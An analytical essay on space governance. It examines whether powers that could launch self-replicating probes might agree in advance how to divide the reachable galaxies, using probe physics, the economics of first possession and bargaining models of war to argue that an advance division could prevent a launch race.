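# Dividing the Reachable Universe in Advance to Prevent a Race to Launch

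## What would be divided, and why in advance

An advance division of the reachable universe is a proposed agreement on who will control which stars and galaxies, to be made before anyone launches spacecraft to settle them. It belongs to space governance, the field that deals with rules for using what lies beyond Earth. It aims to prevent a launch race, in which parties send such spacecraft sooner, faster or in greater numbers than they would if they did not expect rivals to do the same.

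Suppose two powers, A and B, can each send out a fleet able to settle most of the galaxies that anyone will ever reach. Both would rather wait, because with another century they could build better spacecraft and think harder about what to do with the galaxies. But no settled rule determines who owns an empty galaxy, so it goes to whoever arrives first and can hold it. If A waits and B launches, A's probes may find B's machines already at work. A therefore has reason to launch if it suspects that B is nervous, even if it doesn't think B is greedy, and B has the same grounds for suspecting A. Each then launches to avoid coming second, even though both would have preferred to wait.

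In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) applied this reasoning to alien civilisations. They argued that each might be content to leave the universe unsettled but would still launch, because launching takes few resources and a rival might one day use its galaxies for bad ends. Each side would see its own launch as a reasonable defence, but the other would have to treat it as an attack. These civilisations have never met and so have no chance to bargain, whereas two powers on the same planet do.

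### The probes, and how soon someone could launch them

A probe here is an uncrewed spacecraft that settles another star system and builds copies of itself there to send further, also known as a von Neumann probe. Because it makes what it needs from local rock and starlight, the sender has to ship very little. Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew on the example of an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a large tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. They settled on a payload of 30 grams, not counting the rockets needed to brake on arrival. They kept 500 tons as a cautious upper limit, based on the payload of a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

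The energy for the launches would come from the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, automated machines start on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. They mine the planet, throw the material into orbit and turn about half of it into solar collectors, which beam power back for more mining. Even if each batch of rock takes five years to become a working collector in orbit, the process uses up the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Sending two fusion-braked probes at 80% of the speed of light to each of 762 million galaxies would then take six hours of the Sun's output. Antimatter rockets would allow 99% of the speed of light and bring 4.13 billion galaxies within range. At that speed a collision with a speck of dust could destroy a probe, so Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 40 probes per galaxy, which would still take less than two and a half hours of the Sun's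 output.

The launcher aims these probes at every galaxy more or less at once, rather than having them spread from star to star. Two or three generations of probes are enough to reach nearly every star. A single launch campaign can therefore cover nearly everything, so a rival has much to fear from it.

Armstrong and Sandberg named the density of intergalactic dust and the efficiency of the rockets as the weakest parts of their design. With ten times as many large dust grains, it would become difficult to get beyond the small cluster of galaxies around the Milky Way. The race is most dangerous if small probes work, because with a 500-ton payload the same campaigns would require roughly 750 to 11,400 years of the Sun's output. That delay is negligible on a cosmic scale, but it would give a rival ample time to notice and respond, so A and B would have much less reason to panic.

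None of this requires new physics, but it does require an enormous amount of engineering that machines carry out without people, so the date depends heavily on AI. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed "the next few millennia" for AI and self-copying machines. More recent writers expect faster progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect very rapid technological development even if AI systems never start improving their own software and computing power stops growing. *Space governance*, Fin Moorhouse's profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also ties fast settlement by probes to advanced AI, because wide settlement looks very hard without automated engineering and a good deal easier with it.

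The contest could also begin well before the first interstellar launch. The research group Forethought warns in *How to Make the Future Better* that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could grab unowned resources inside the solar system and make its superiority permanent. Those resources offer something like a billionfold increase in energy, which would also give whoever held them the means to launch.

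### The reachable universe and the cost of waiting

The reachable universe consists of all the galaxies that a probe leaving now at nearly the speed of light could ever reach. It has an edge because the space between clusters of galaxies is expanding faster and faster, so even light leaving Earth today would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, put that edge 16.5 billion light years away. He calculated that the region inside it, which he calls the "affectable universe", contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounded to 20 billion because the counts are uncertain. Those galaxies are less than 5% of the ones astronomers can currently observe. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 4.13 billion is lower because they counted only bright galaxies and assumed coasting probes, which the expansion of space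 gradually slows. A probe that keeps up a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far as light would, and since volume goes with the cube of distance, it can reach only a thousandth of the space.

The edge is also closing in, by about one light year per year. A sphere that loses one light year from a radius of 16.5 billion loses three times that fraction of its volume, or roughly one part in 5.5 billion. Ord gives the loss as about one part in 5 billion a year, which comes to some three galaxies. Longer delays cost as follows on his figures, and the proportions hardly change for slower probes:

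| Delay before launch | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 galaxies |

Each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the whole. Ord (2020) had already argued in *The precipice* that the share lost is what matters, and that receding galaxies do not justify "a grand strategy of haste". A year's delay makes up for this loss if it improves the speed of the probes, the odds of surviving until launch or the quality of what people do on arrival by the same proportion. Waiting the century that A and B would have liked would lose one part in 50 million.

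Ord calculated the loss from delay for humanity as a whole. Each of two rivals must also consider the risk that the other launches first, which is a much larger concern. Suppose A thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that B will launch in the coming year, and that A would then lose half of what it could otherwise have had. A's expected loss from waiting that year is one part in 2,000, which is 2.5 million times the loss from the expansion of space. These odds are invented, but even if they were a thousand times too high, the expected loss from B launching first would still be 2,500 times the loss from expansion. If expansion were the only concern, A could reflect for millions of years and lose very little, so the reason to hurry is B.

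All these figures depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, staying constant. Current measurements fit this assumption but do not yet rule out the alternatives. If the acceleration faded away, the reachable universe might have no edge. If dark energy grew stronger, it could tear the universe apart and leave much less time.

### What the parties would agree to

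Under an advance division, the parties agree on who will control which space resources before any of them launches. Each party gets a claim to either specific galaxies or a fixed share of the reachable universe, such as a tenth. A claim holds whether or not its owner has reached the place, and reaching someone else's galaxy first gives no right to it. As long as everyone complies, A gains nothing at B's expense by launching early. A still loses its portion of three galaxies a year by waiting, but nobody would start a race over that loss.

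A launch ban, the more obvious remedy, would leave the incentive to race in place. If the ban lapsed, or someone suspected a hidden fleet, an unowned universe would still go to whoever was quickest. Moorhouse also doubts that delaying risky moves in space is enough on its own, since a serious delay can require more agreement between countries than anyone can get. A ban and an advance division work well together, because a ban is easier to keep when there is less to gain by cheating. Forethought lists delaying decisions about space and improving those decisions as separate aims, and an advance division falls under the second.

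A shared launch authority, a single body that sends every probe on behalf of all parties, would settle who launches but not necessarily who gets what. If it left that open, A and B could fight over control of the authority for the same reasons they would have raced to launch. With a division in place, each can send its own probes to its own galaxies.

Common ownership would make the whole reachable universe the joint property of everyone. Moorhouse objects that a rule requiring people to share all resources leaves them little reason to go and get any. The need for joint owners to agree on what their property is for seems a more serious problem at this scale, because people disagree deeply about what a good use of a galaxy would be. A division into equal shares could leave everyone just as well off and let each claimant decide alone how to use their share.

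The agreement has to come first because a launch is hard to undo. No later craft can catch a probe that left early enough at close to the speed of light. A radio signal can overtake it, but the signal fades with distance, and the probe will turn back only if it was built to follow such a command. Moorhouse suggests requiring every uncrewed mission to be able to respond to messages from Earth, but that requirement would also have to be in place before launch.

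He also gives a political reason for acting early. Governments care little about gains in the far future, so they may give ground on distant galaxies more readily than on asteroids they hope to mine soon, and may even vote generously as an easy way to show goodwill. He admits it isn't obvious that this happens in practice. Moreover, a state that signs because the galaxies seem worthless has made no real sacrifice, and its commitment won't be tested until it starts to value them.

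### Owning a galaxy and holding one

A claim to a galaxy is a right that other parties have agreed to respect. It differs from control, which means having machines there that can use the galaxy and keep others out. On Earth the two usually go together, because courts and police enforce title deeds. In this case, a party could hold a claim for billions of years before it controlled the galaxy. Ord calculates that it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies even at the speed of light, so for most of that time most claims would be to places where nobody has arrived.

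Nothing that travels more than about 8.2 billion light years from Earth, half the radius of the reachable universe, can ever return or get a signal home. Only about 2 billion galaxies, roughly one in eight of those reachable, lie within that limit. A claimant who stayed on Earth could hold a valid right to any of the others and never find out who controlled it.

Some people think the right would be worth nothing. *On owning galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the belief that property rights will survive an AI "singularity" to "a huge lack of imagination". A commenter on the post imagines the head of an AI company who would much rather rule everything than be a trillionaire, and who would have to buy off only a few people rather than all property owners. This is a fair objection to assuming that today's shares will automatically become claims to galaxies. It is weaker against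 a division that the parties deliberately build into the probes, which would not depend on old property law surviving. But the commenter's point about numbers still applies, because those who can launch need one another's consent and may not need anyone else's.

### From a suggestion to detailed schemes

Moorhouse's profile for 80,000 Hours outlines the idea. Among the promising things to decide early, he lists how to resolve disputes over property in space "or allocate property in advance", and he warns that without clear rules players may race to grab what they can. He doesn't settle on a mechanism, but asks whether to set rules now for ownership far beyond the solar system and what the best rules would look like. When he wrote the profile, he thought fewer than five people were researching space governance with a focus on the very long term. As arguments against starting, he notes that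 later decisions, especially those made after powerful AI arrives, could override early rules, and that rules that did last might be worse than the ones people would have written later.

Detailed schemes existed by 2026. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast, came with a supplement on space governance that proposes permanent, tradable property rights over galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique posted on LessWrong that July, accepts that there should be claims but argues against letting people sell them. In August, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) took up the supplement's passing remark that every probe might carry a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task) to stop the new colony from sending out probes "to seize space resources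 that belong to others".

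## What a party gains by launching first

Launching first benefits a party only if its probes arrive before a rival's and it can keep what they reach. But engines improve, so a rival that launches ten years later may still arrive sooner, and a rival that arrives second may be strong enough to seize the territory.

### When a later probe passes an earlier one

Suppose A sends a probe towards a distant star at speed vA, and T years later B sends a faster one after it at speed vB. If speeds are fractions of the speed of light, distances come out in light years. At the moment B launches, A's probe is T·vA ahead. B gains on it at vB − vA, so catching up takes T·vA/(vB − vA) years, and in that time B's probe covers a distance of

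d = T·vA·vB/(vB − vA)

A is first to everything nearer than d, and B is first to everything beyond it. A head start of ten years gives these distances:

| Speed of A's probe | Speed of B's probe | Where B passes A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 light years |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 99 light years |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | about 1,100 light years |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | about 11,100 light years |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | never |

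A sphere with a radius of 99 light years around the Sun holds only about 16,000 of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars, given a local density of about four stars per thousand cubic light years. Even a radius of 1,100 light years takes in at most 22 million stars, or one in 4,500.

Other galaxies are so far away that a head start matters very little against a rival with faster probes. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, and B could make up a ten-year delay on the way there by travelling faster by just four millionths of the speed of light. Sandberg (2018) used the same algebra in *Space races* to work out when waiting is worthwhile, and found that a gain of one billionth of the speed of light justifies a year's delay on a journey of a billion light years. These calculations leave out the expansion of space, but their scale is about right. A party that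 launches in a hurry, with probes its rivals can soon improve on, should expect to win little beyond its own neighbourhood.

The dangerous case is the bottom row of the table, where both probes fly at the same speed. A then keeps its ten-year lead all the way to the edge of the reachable universe.

### Why speeds stop improving

Sandberg's model concerns technologically mature parties, which can convert matter entirely into energy and automate anything that happens in nature, but cannot travel faster than light. A party with a fixed stock of matter turns a fraction f of it into probes and converts the rest into energy to accelerate them. The probes then travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Probes made from half the matter reach 87% of light speed. Probes made from a tenth of it reach 99.5%, but they are far fewer or much lighter.

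The probes must also stop. To brake from 87% of light speed, a perfectly efficient rocket has to start with 3.7 times the mass of its payload, and from 99.5% it has to start with about 20 times. By Sandberg's formula, a rocket with fusion engines would have to start with roughly 64,000 times the mass of its payload, even at the lower speed.

Dust also limits how fast a probe can travel. Sandberg assumed that a probe cannot survive a collision with more energy than it takes to break all the probe's chemical bonds. Under that assumption, a 30-gram probe that hits a 2.5-microgram grain survives only below about 13% of light speed, whereas a 30-kilogram probe could survive the same collision at 99.5%. Heavier probes can therefore go faster, if their owner has enough energy to accelerate them. Interstellar gas also limits speed, because it strikes a fast probe like a beam of protons, heating it.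 A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, though a long thin probe could go faster.

Dust and gas impose the same limits on everyone, and a party can reach those limits without an empire. The solar system has enough energy for a launch at 87% of light speed. To launch so fast that the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes an obstacle, a party would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as the one it needs for 87%. Two mature rivals should therefore end up with very similar probes.

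A head start may not decide who arrives first, though, even if the rivals' probes travel at similar speeds. Over a billion light years, a probe that is faster by one part in 100 million makes up a ten-year head start, and neither side could measure its rival's engines that precisely. Sandberg describes a launch at the speed limit as a gamble that one's own probe turns out faster or the competitor's fails on the way. He thinks this might lead parties to send probes that will quite likely fail, and that it makes launching first more tempting.

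### A rich party against a poor one

Sandberg concludes that if two groups start from the same place at the same time, and their probes travel below the speed limit, the group with more resources wins everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations and uses its extra energy to make them faster. The poorer group could give up most of its targets and put all its energy into a few fast probes, but if the richer group sees this, it can do the same and still arrive first.

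That result depends on both sides being able to see what the other is doing, and on both waiting. Sandberg reasons that sensible rivals may wait until their technology is mature, since better engines are worth the delay, and then the richer one takes everything. A poorer group that foresees this loss has no reason to wait, and he notes that "stealthy early launching may be desirable" for it.

So unlike in the simplest version of the story, A and B may not be equally nervous. The richer party can wait if it can watch its rival closely. But the poorer party has the stronger motive to launch early and in secret. The richer party knows this and has to worry about anything its rival might be hiding, so it may rush to launch even if it would win an open race.

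### Using the first systems to go faster

A head start that wins only nearby stars can still matter if those stars supply the energy for faster launches. In Sandberg's example, Group 1 controls 80% of the solar system's initial resources and sends a probe to a destination 200 light years away. The probe travels at 83% of light speed and arrives in 240 years. Group 2 can reach only 55% of light speed, so a direct trip would take it 361 years. Instead it settles nearby systems, pools their energy and launches a faster probe at the target, arriving after 214 years. Group 2 must gather energy for at least seven years to catch up, but if it takes more than 40, Group 1's lead is too long.

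The example ignores the time it takes to turn a newly settled system into a launch site. Armstrong and Sandberg had estimated this at about 40 years, which would be enough to lose the race in the example. Over millions of light years, 40 years hardly matters, and the strategy works well. Sandberg also points out that Group 1 made a mistake, since it could have sent faster probes to the same nearby systems and claimed them first.

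The 99 light years are a negligible share of the universe, but they give their holder thousands of stars with which to launch the next wave. This advantage ends once everyone's probes reach the speed limit, because extra energy can no longer make them faster. It can still produce more probes, and Sandberg notes that a competitor at the limit might devote any amount of resources to them, as if buying lottery tickets.

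### Whether early settlers can keep what they reach

These advantages would not make an early launch attractive if latecomers could simply take over a settled system. The launch race therefore requires defence dominance, which Sandberg assumes: holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it. A settler who can turn matter into energy can burn the system's resources instead of surrendering them, leaving the invader with less than it used in the attack. But this threat deters only an invader who wants the resources. An invader who fears what the settler will do with a galaxy might accept its destruction, and that fear was one of Armstrong and Sandberg's reasons for launching.

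Beren Millidge, excerpted in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), argues that defence is dominant because an invasion fleet has to stop at its target, whereas a missile can hit at full speed. The fleet cannot count on friendly equipment at the destination to slow it down, so it must carry its braking fuel and the extra fuel needed to accelerate that fuel. A settler's probe must also brake, but it might weigh only grams, while the invader must bring enough to defeat whatever the settler has built since landing. Distance also favours the defender. An attacker 100 light years away sees the target as it was a century ago, and must wait another century after a strike to learn whether it worked.

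Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, drew on Millidge's analysis to argue that mature civilisations will probably keep the galaxies they are first to settle. Millidge is more cautious, and admits in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* to not being a physicist and possibly being wrong on specifics. The attacker's goal also matters. If large energy-collecting structures are too bulky to dodge missiles, an attacker may find them easy to destroy, even though capturing the system would still take a great deal of resources.

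More seriously, these arguments apply only to systems that have had time to arm. A's lead on arrival at distance L is T(1 − L/d), which shrinks steadily from ten years at home to nothing at distance d, where B overtakes A. If A travels at 0.9 of the speed of light and B at 0.99, A's colony 50 light years out has five years before B's probe arrives. If a colony needs five years to become defensible, A can hold only the systems within about 50 light years, an eighth of those it reaches first. Five years of self-copying industry might be an overwhelming lead against a rival settler that starts from one small probe, but it might not be against a missile that left at the same time as B's probe.

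### How a race uses up its prize

Economists have studied what happens when property goes to whoever gets there first, mostly in the case of land. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) gives the example of an empty plot in the American West and farmers in the East whose tools and labour earn 200 a year. What they could earn on the western plot rises by 10 every year and reaches 200 in year t, which is the best time to move. But if the land goes to the first occupant, someone will move a year early and lose 10 in order to own all the later gains. Someone else will then move two years early to beat them, and so on.

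At a discount rate of 10%, the rush stops ten years before t. Valued in year t, the losses from farming too soon are then 1,100, equal to the later gains over staying in the East. The land now has an owner, but because the losses cancel the gains, nobody is better off than if the land had never existed.

Haddock prefers to assign ownership before anyone moves, which gives the owner every reason to wait until year t. This works for resources that people can identify in advance, as astronomers already can with galaxies. It also needs an authority strong enough to enforce the title. In a footnote, Haddock admits that several governments might compete to seize the title themselves, which would replace the original race with one between governments. Two powers with no government above them would have to create the titles by agreement.

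Homesteading, under which the United States gave public land to people who settled it, is the standard historical example of a race to claim property. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) addresses the waste homesteading caused by encouraging settlers to race. In the Oklahoma land rushes, settlers literally raced to claim land. *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2020) collects the timing and location of more than 73,000 claims from five rushes and a lottery, and treats the rushes as a contest in which people competed with time instead of money.

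A rush to settle may benefit a government even when it wastes the settlers' effort. *Why the Rush?* (Allen and Leonard, 2026) argues that homesteading hurried millions of people into particular areas and so secured American control there without military force. A power that wanted to control nearby stars before anyone could contest that control might welcome a rush for the same reason, and would see a division that removed the hurry as a loss.

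Races waste the most resources when the competitors are evenly matched. If one is far ahead, the others have little reason to try, and the leader need not hurry. Lueck (1995) found that where first possession threatens to cause a race, the law tends to assign possession when the claimants differ most. By the same logic, two powers with nearly equal launch technology would waste the most in a race to launch.

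The comparison with land fails in one respect, because early farmers lose years of income while an early launch uses very little of a mature civilisation's energy. Sandberg concludes that even a very fast expansion would use only a tiny share of the resources it reaches. The parties would instead lose the century of thinking they wanted before deciding what the probes should do, and possibly much of the universe if the probes then fight over it or use it badly. Sandberg warns that "no or bad ground rules" at the start could lead to major waste, because nobody can enforce coordination once the settlements are too far apart to influence one another.

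*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how bad such a race could get. Probes land at a star, build a colony and send out more probes, and nobody can enforce ownership of an empty system. Colonists differ in what they value, but those who stop to build something lasting fall behind. After enough generations, the frontier belongs to those who do whatever keeps them ahead. Colonies there grow enormously and spend that growth on the next launch, yet on average only one of a colony's probes survives to found another. If more survived, some colonies could give up part of their growth to launch sooner or farther, and they would become the new frontier. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns through the easy fuel and leaves charcoal behind.

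Even these colonists would not launch as soon as they could. Hanson finds that if a probe faces the same risk of destruction in each light year it travels, frontier colonies compete best by waiting until growth at home begins to slow, but no longer. Waiting helps because a growing colony can soon send many more probes.

His result also requires many generations for selection to work. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would need only a few, as Sandberg points out in contrasting the two models, so natural selection would have little to act on. A and B could still deliberately bring about a milder version of the result if each strips its early systems to get ahead of the other. Hanson (2008) later argued that our descendants' behavior at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, which is a reason to settle the rules before expansion begins.

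### Whether the stars are where the contest happens

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about two races, one of which is for resources inside the solar system. They compare it with Russia's growth from a modest realm in the mid-1500s to an empire 50 times as large by 1900, partly through better military technology. They note that modern Russia owes much of its power to the land it kept. Whoever won the race for the solar system's resources could dominate everyone else without fighting.

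The other race they describe is to claim star systems. They calculate that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of light speed would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute, and that such probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade. Because star systems appear to be easier to defend than to attack, they think first movers could lock in the initial allocation indefinitely. Early international agreements might replace an all-out race with a more widely supported arrangement, in which parties gain more by cooperating than by acting alone.

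Some people who work on space governance think the race to the stars will hardly matter. They expect parties to compete for control of Earth, then of the Sun's energy, then of the galaxy, with the contest decided before the third stage. Self-copying machines would build solar collectors at a growing rate, so a small lead would soon become a large one. If the leader's collectors grow eightyfold in four years, a rival who starts four years late would need $40 billion to match a leader who began with $500 million. The leader could then prevent the rival's launch by placing collectors nearer the Sun to shade the rival's, or disrupt the laser beam pushing the rival's probe so that the probe never reaches full speed. A party that spent its early resources on reaching Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would probably lose to one that spent them on capturing the Sun's energy.

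This is a good argument against racing to the stars before anyone controls much of the Sun's energy. But it works as a forecast only if rivals do nothing for years while the leader builds. Any party with self-copying machines would have an urgent reason to use them, and an industry large enough to dominate the solar system would be hard to hide, so several parties might well reach the final stage together. The view doesn't conflict much with Moorhouse and MacAskill, who worry about the solar system too. It does mean that a division of the galaxies would have to come early, because once one party controls the Sun, there is no launch race left to prevent and nobody else has anything to bargain with.

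The launch race therefore arises only under fairly specific conditions. At least two parties must be able to launch, with neither able to stop the other or see everything it does. Their probes must be close to a common speed limit, or the early launcher must be able to use nearby stars to stay ahead. New colonies must become defensible before faster rivals or their missiles arrive. And the parties must care about galaxies that will benefit them, if at all, only after millions of years. The speed condition is most likely to hold between mature civilisations and least likely to hold in the first years of interstellar flight, so the incentive to launch early should grow as the technology improves.

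Even if A doubts that these conditions hold, it still has an incentive to launch first, because a launch takes so little energy. A can send crude probes now and better ones later, and if B's probes overtake the crude ones, A has lost only the energy from a few hours of sunlight. The greater risk for A is that B notices the first launch and responds with all its resources.

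## When an agreed division beats a race

Both A and B lose something by racing to launch, whoever wins, so they should be able to find a division that leaves both better off than racing would. Fearon (1995) made this argument about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Both sides know before a war that fighting will destroy things they value, so they could agree in advance on roughly the outcome they expect and avoid those losses. Fearon asked what prevents states from reaching such an agreement.

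In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight over it instead, the fight costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

### The range of acceptable splits

A launch race uses up part of the prize, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) models war the same way. Suppose the whole reachable universe counts as 1, the race wastes a fraction w of it, and party i expects to win a share p(i) of what remains. Racing is then worth p(i)(1 − w) to party i, which should accept any agreed share at least that large.

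Suppose A expects 0.6, B expects 0.4, and the race would waste 0.2. A needs at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and B needs at least 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These minimums add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to bargain over, so any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 satisfies both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

Where the two sides settle within that range depends on how they bargain. In Powell's version, one side makes a final offer that gives the other exactly its minimum, and keeps the rest, including everything that fighting would have destroyed. If B could make the final offer, it would give A 0.48 and keep 0.52, the larger share, even though A expects to do better in a race. The model doesn't account for fairness. A country that cannot launch anything has p = 0 and a minimum of zero, so it gets a share only if someone else wants it to have one.

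For parties that value every galaxy equally, the range of divisions that both prefer to a race is as wide as the fraction of resources the race would waste. Nobody knows how large that fraction would be. The launches themselves would use negligible energy. But Sandberg points out that saving resources for the far future could achieve 10³⁰ times as much as using them too early, so a race that led to early fighting might waste almost everything. If the rivals instead raced, respected each other's conquests and then used their galaxies sensibly, they might waste only a thousandth. The range would then run from 0.5994 to 0.6004. That range spans 20 million galaxies, but to agree on a division within it, A and B would have to agree almost exactly on how the race would turn out.

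### How attitudes to risk widen the range

So far it hasn't mattered whether A's 0.6 means a guaranteed 60% of the universe or a 60% chance of all of it. A party that values resources linearly, so that twice as many galaxies are exactly twice as good, is indifferent between the two. Most people don't value money this way. Suppose a party's satisfaction is proportional to the square root of its resources. A 50% chance of everything gives it half its maximum satisfaction on average. A guaranteed quarter does the same, because the square root of 1/4 is 1/2. The party would therefore prefer any guaranteed share above a quarter to the gamble.

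If the winner of the race takes everything that survives, the smallest share that a party with square-root utility would accept is p²(1 − w). A would then settle for 0.29 and B for 0.13, so any share for A from 0.29 to 0.87 would suit both. Even if the race wasted nothing, the range would run from 0.36 to 0.84. If A's utility is linear and only B dislikes risk, A still needs at least 0.48, but it can benefit from B's caution, because B would let A have as much as 0.87 to avoid the gamble.

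Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. In its example, each controls 10 units of resources today. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take everything, and end up with 10,000 units while the other falls to 1. Both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 100 units to 1,000 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each values the gamble at 100 units, so both would accept any split of the 10,000 units that gives each side at least 1%. An even split remains acceptable to both as long as the weaker side's chance of winning is at least about 8%. If the loser kept its original 10 units, then at even odds each would need at least 316 units to accept a split.

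The surplus, meaning what remains once both sides have their minimum, shrinks as the odds become lopsided. It is 98% of the total at even odds, 60% when one side has a 90% chance, and 9% when one side has a 99% chance. If the odds are even today but will be 90 to 10 next year, waiting a year will cut the surplus from 98% to 60%, whichever side pulls ahead. Forethought shows that in this model both sides should always expect the surplus to shrink with time, provided they share the same evidence and update on it rationally. The leader may still be tempted to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share for signing now.

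Powell argues that because fighting wastes resources, some agreement is better than fighting even for parties that like risk. A party that enjoys gambling would turn down a safe share, but it could agree to draw lots for the universe at the same odds as the race and avoid wasting resources on racing.

### Wants that run out and wants that don't

Most people are probably cautious in this way and fairly easy to satisfy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, note that nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI. Since an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have, most would gain from an insurance-like arrangement that shares some of the winnings. They think the same holds for power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's.

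They also argue that enough economic growth would make generosity very cheap. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. A planner who cares only slightly about animals might permit factory farming in a poor society but pay to end it in a rich enough one. In such a world, whether the powerful care at all about other people's values matters more than how much they care. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity.

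One millionth of the reachable universe is 20,000 galaxies. A group that wanted a secure home and room to live by its own customs could get practically everything it wanted from that share. If all parties were like this, they would hardly need to bargain. But Bostrom and colleagues restrict the argument to values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy, that nobody directly opposes, and that compete with other values only for resources.

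A party that wants as many happy lives as matter and energy allow will never have enough, because it values its last galaxy as much as its first. Such parties may well dominate this bargain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that when people become very rich, their attention shifts to the wants that are hardest to satisfy. The Milky Way alone could meet nearly every limited want, so a party that races for the other 20 billion galaxies probably either has unlimited wants or fears what its rival would do with those galaxies.

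Two linear parties can still share what the race would have wasted, and they can do much better if they want different things. If A cares only about the Milky Way and B values all galaxies equally, A can take the Milky Way and B can take the rest. If A wants beings to be blissful and B wants them to be wise, they could create beings who are both. Forethought thinks such compromises are unlikely between linear parties, because the best use of a galaxy by one side's standards probably does little for the other. Parties with similar goals may have especially little to trade. For example, two believers who want the universe to worship different gods gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist.

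*Moral public goods are a big deal*, another Forethought article, presents a more hopeful view. In its example, people value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everyone values, such as flourishing lives for others. If they pool their resources, each gets a million times as much of the shared good and is a thousand times better off by their own standards. This depends on many people taking part. Two equal powers that pool their resources get only twice as much of the shared good as either could produce alone, so both benefit only if each values that good more than half as much as its private project.

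### Rivals who care what the other side gets

Relative position is harder to satisfy than any of these wants, because growth cannot put both sides ahead. Suppose each party values galaxies linearly but subtracts k for every galaxy its rival holds. Repeating the earlier comparison shows that the range narrows from w to w(1 − k)/(1 + k). With the same odds and waste as before, the results are:

| What each party cares about | A's minimum | B's minimum | Shares for A that satisfy both |
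|---|---|---|---|
| Its own galaxies only (k = 0) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Its own, minus half the rival's (k = 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.55 to 0.61 |
| Its lead over the rival (k = 1) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.58 only |
| Its own, minus twice the rival's (k = 2) | 0.61 | 0.45 | none |

When both parties care only about their lead over the other, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so they cannot both benefit from avoiding the waste. The only split both would accept leaves each exactly as well off as racing. If each cares more about keeping galaxies from its rival than about having them itself, it would give up one of its own to deny its rival one, and both would rather see the galaxies wasted than divided between them.

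A party can reach that position for moral reasons as well as out of rivalry. Someone who expects an autocracy to mistreat its subjects for billions of years may think it better to leave a tenth of the universe empty than to give it to that autocracy. It could help if the division also limited what owners may do with their galaxies, and Forethought suggests restricting uses that others regard as major wrongs. If these restrictions worked, they would lower k, because each side would have less to fear from the other's share.

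A party that cares strongly about what others do can also be extorted. If B cares about animals and A doesn't, A can threaten to mistreat animals unless B hands over part of its share. Forethought considers this a serious danger for any future built on bargaining, because carrying out even a few such threats could do enough harm to outweigh much of what trade achieves.

### Overconfidence, secrets and certain winners

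Overconfidence can also rule out an acceptable split. If both parties value every galaxy equally, they can agree only if the shares they expect to win in a race add up to no more than 1/(1 − w), which is 1.25 when the race wastes 0.2 of the galaxies. If A and B each expect 0.6, they can agree to give A any share from 0.48 to 0.52. If A expects 0.7 and B expects 0.6, they demand at least 0.56 and 0.48, which add up to 1.04. In the $100 example, two people who both felt sure of winning would each demand at least $80.

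Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if rational parties disagree, one side must be keeping information private. He accepts that real analysts may also reason differently about complicated questions. Nobody has sent a probe to another galaxy or fought over a star, so honest disagreement seems quite likely here.

A and B could try to tell each other how strong they are, but each would have reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and sometimes reason to hide it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies than Russia did, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it.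 A party with a hidden launch site would face the same difficulty, because to prove that the site existed, it would have to show its rival where to strike.

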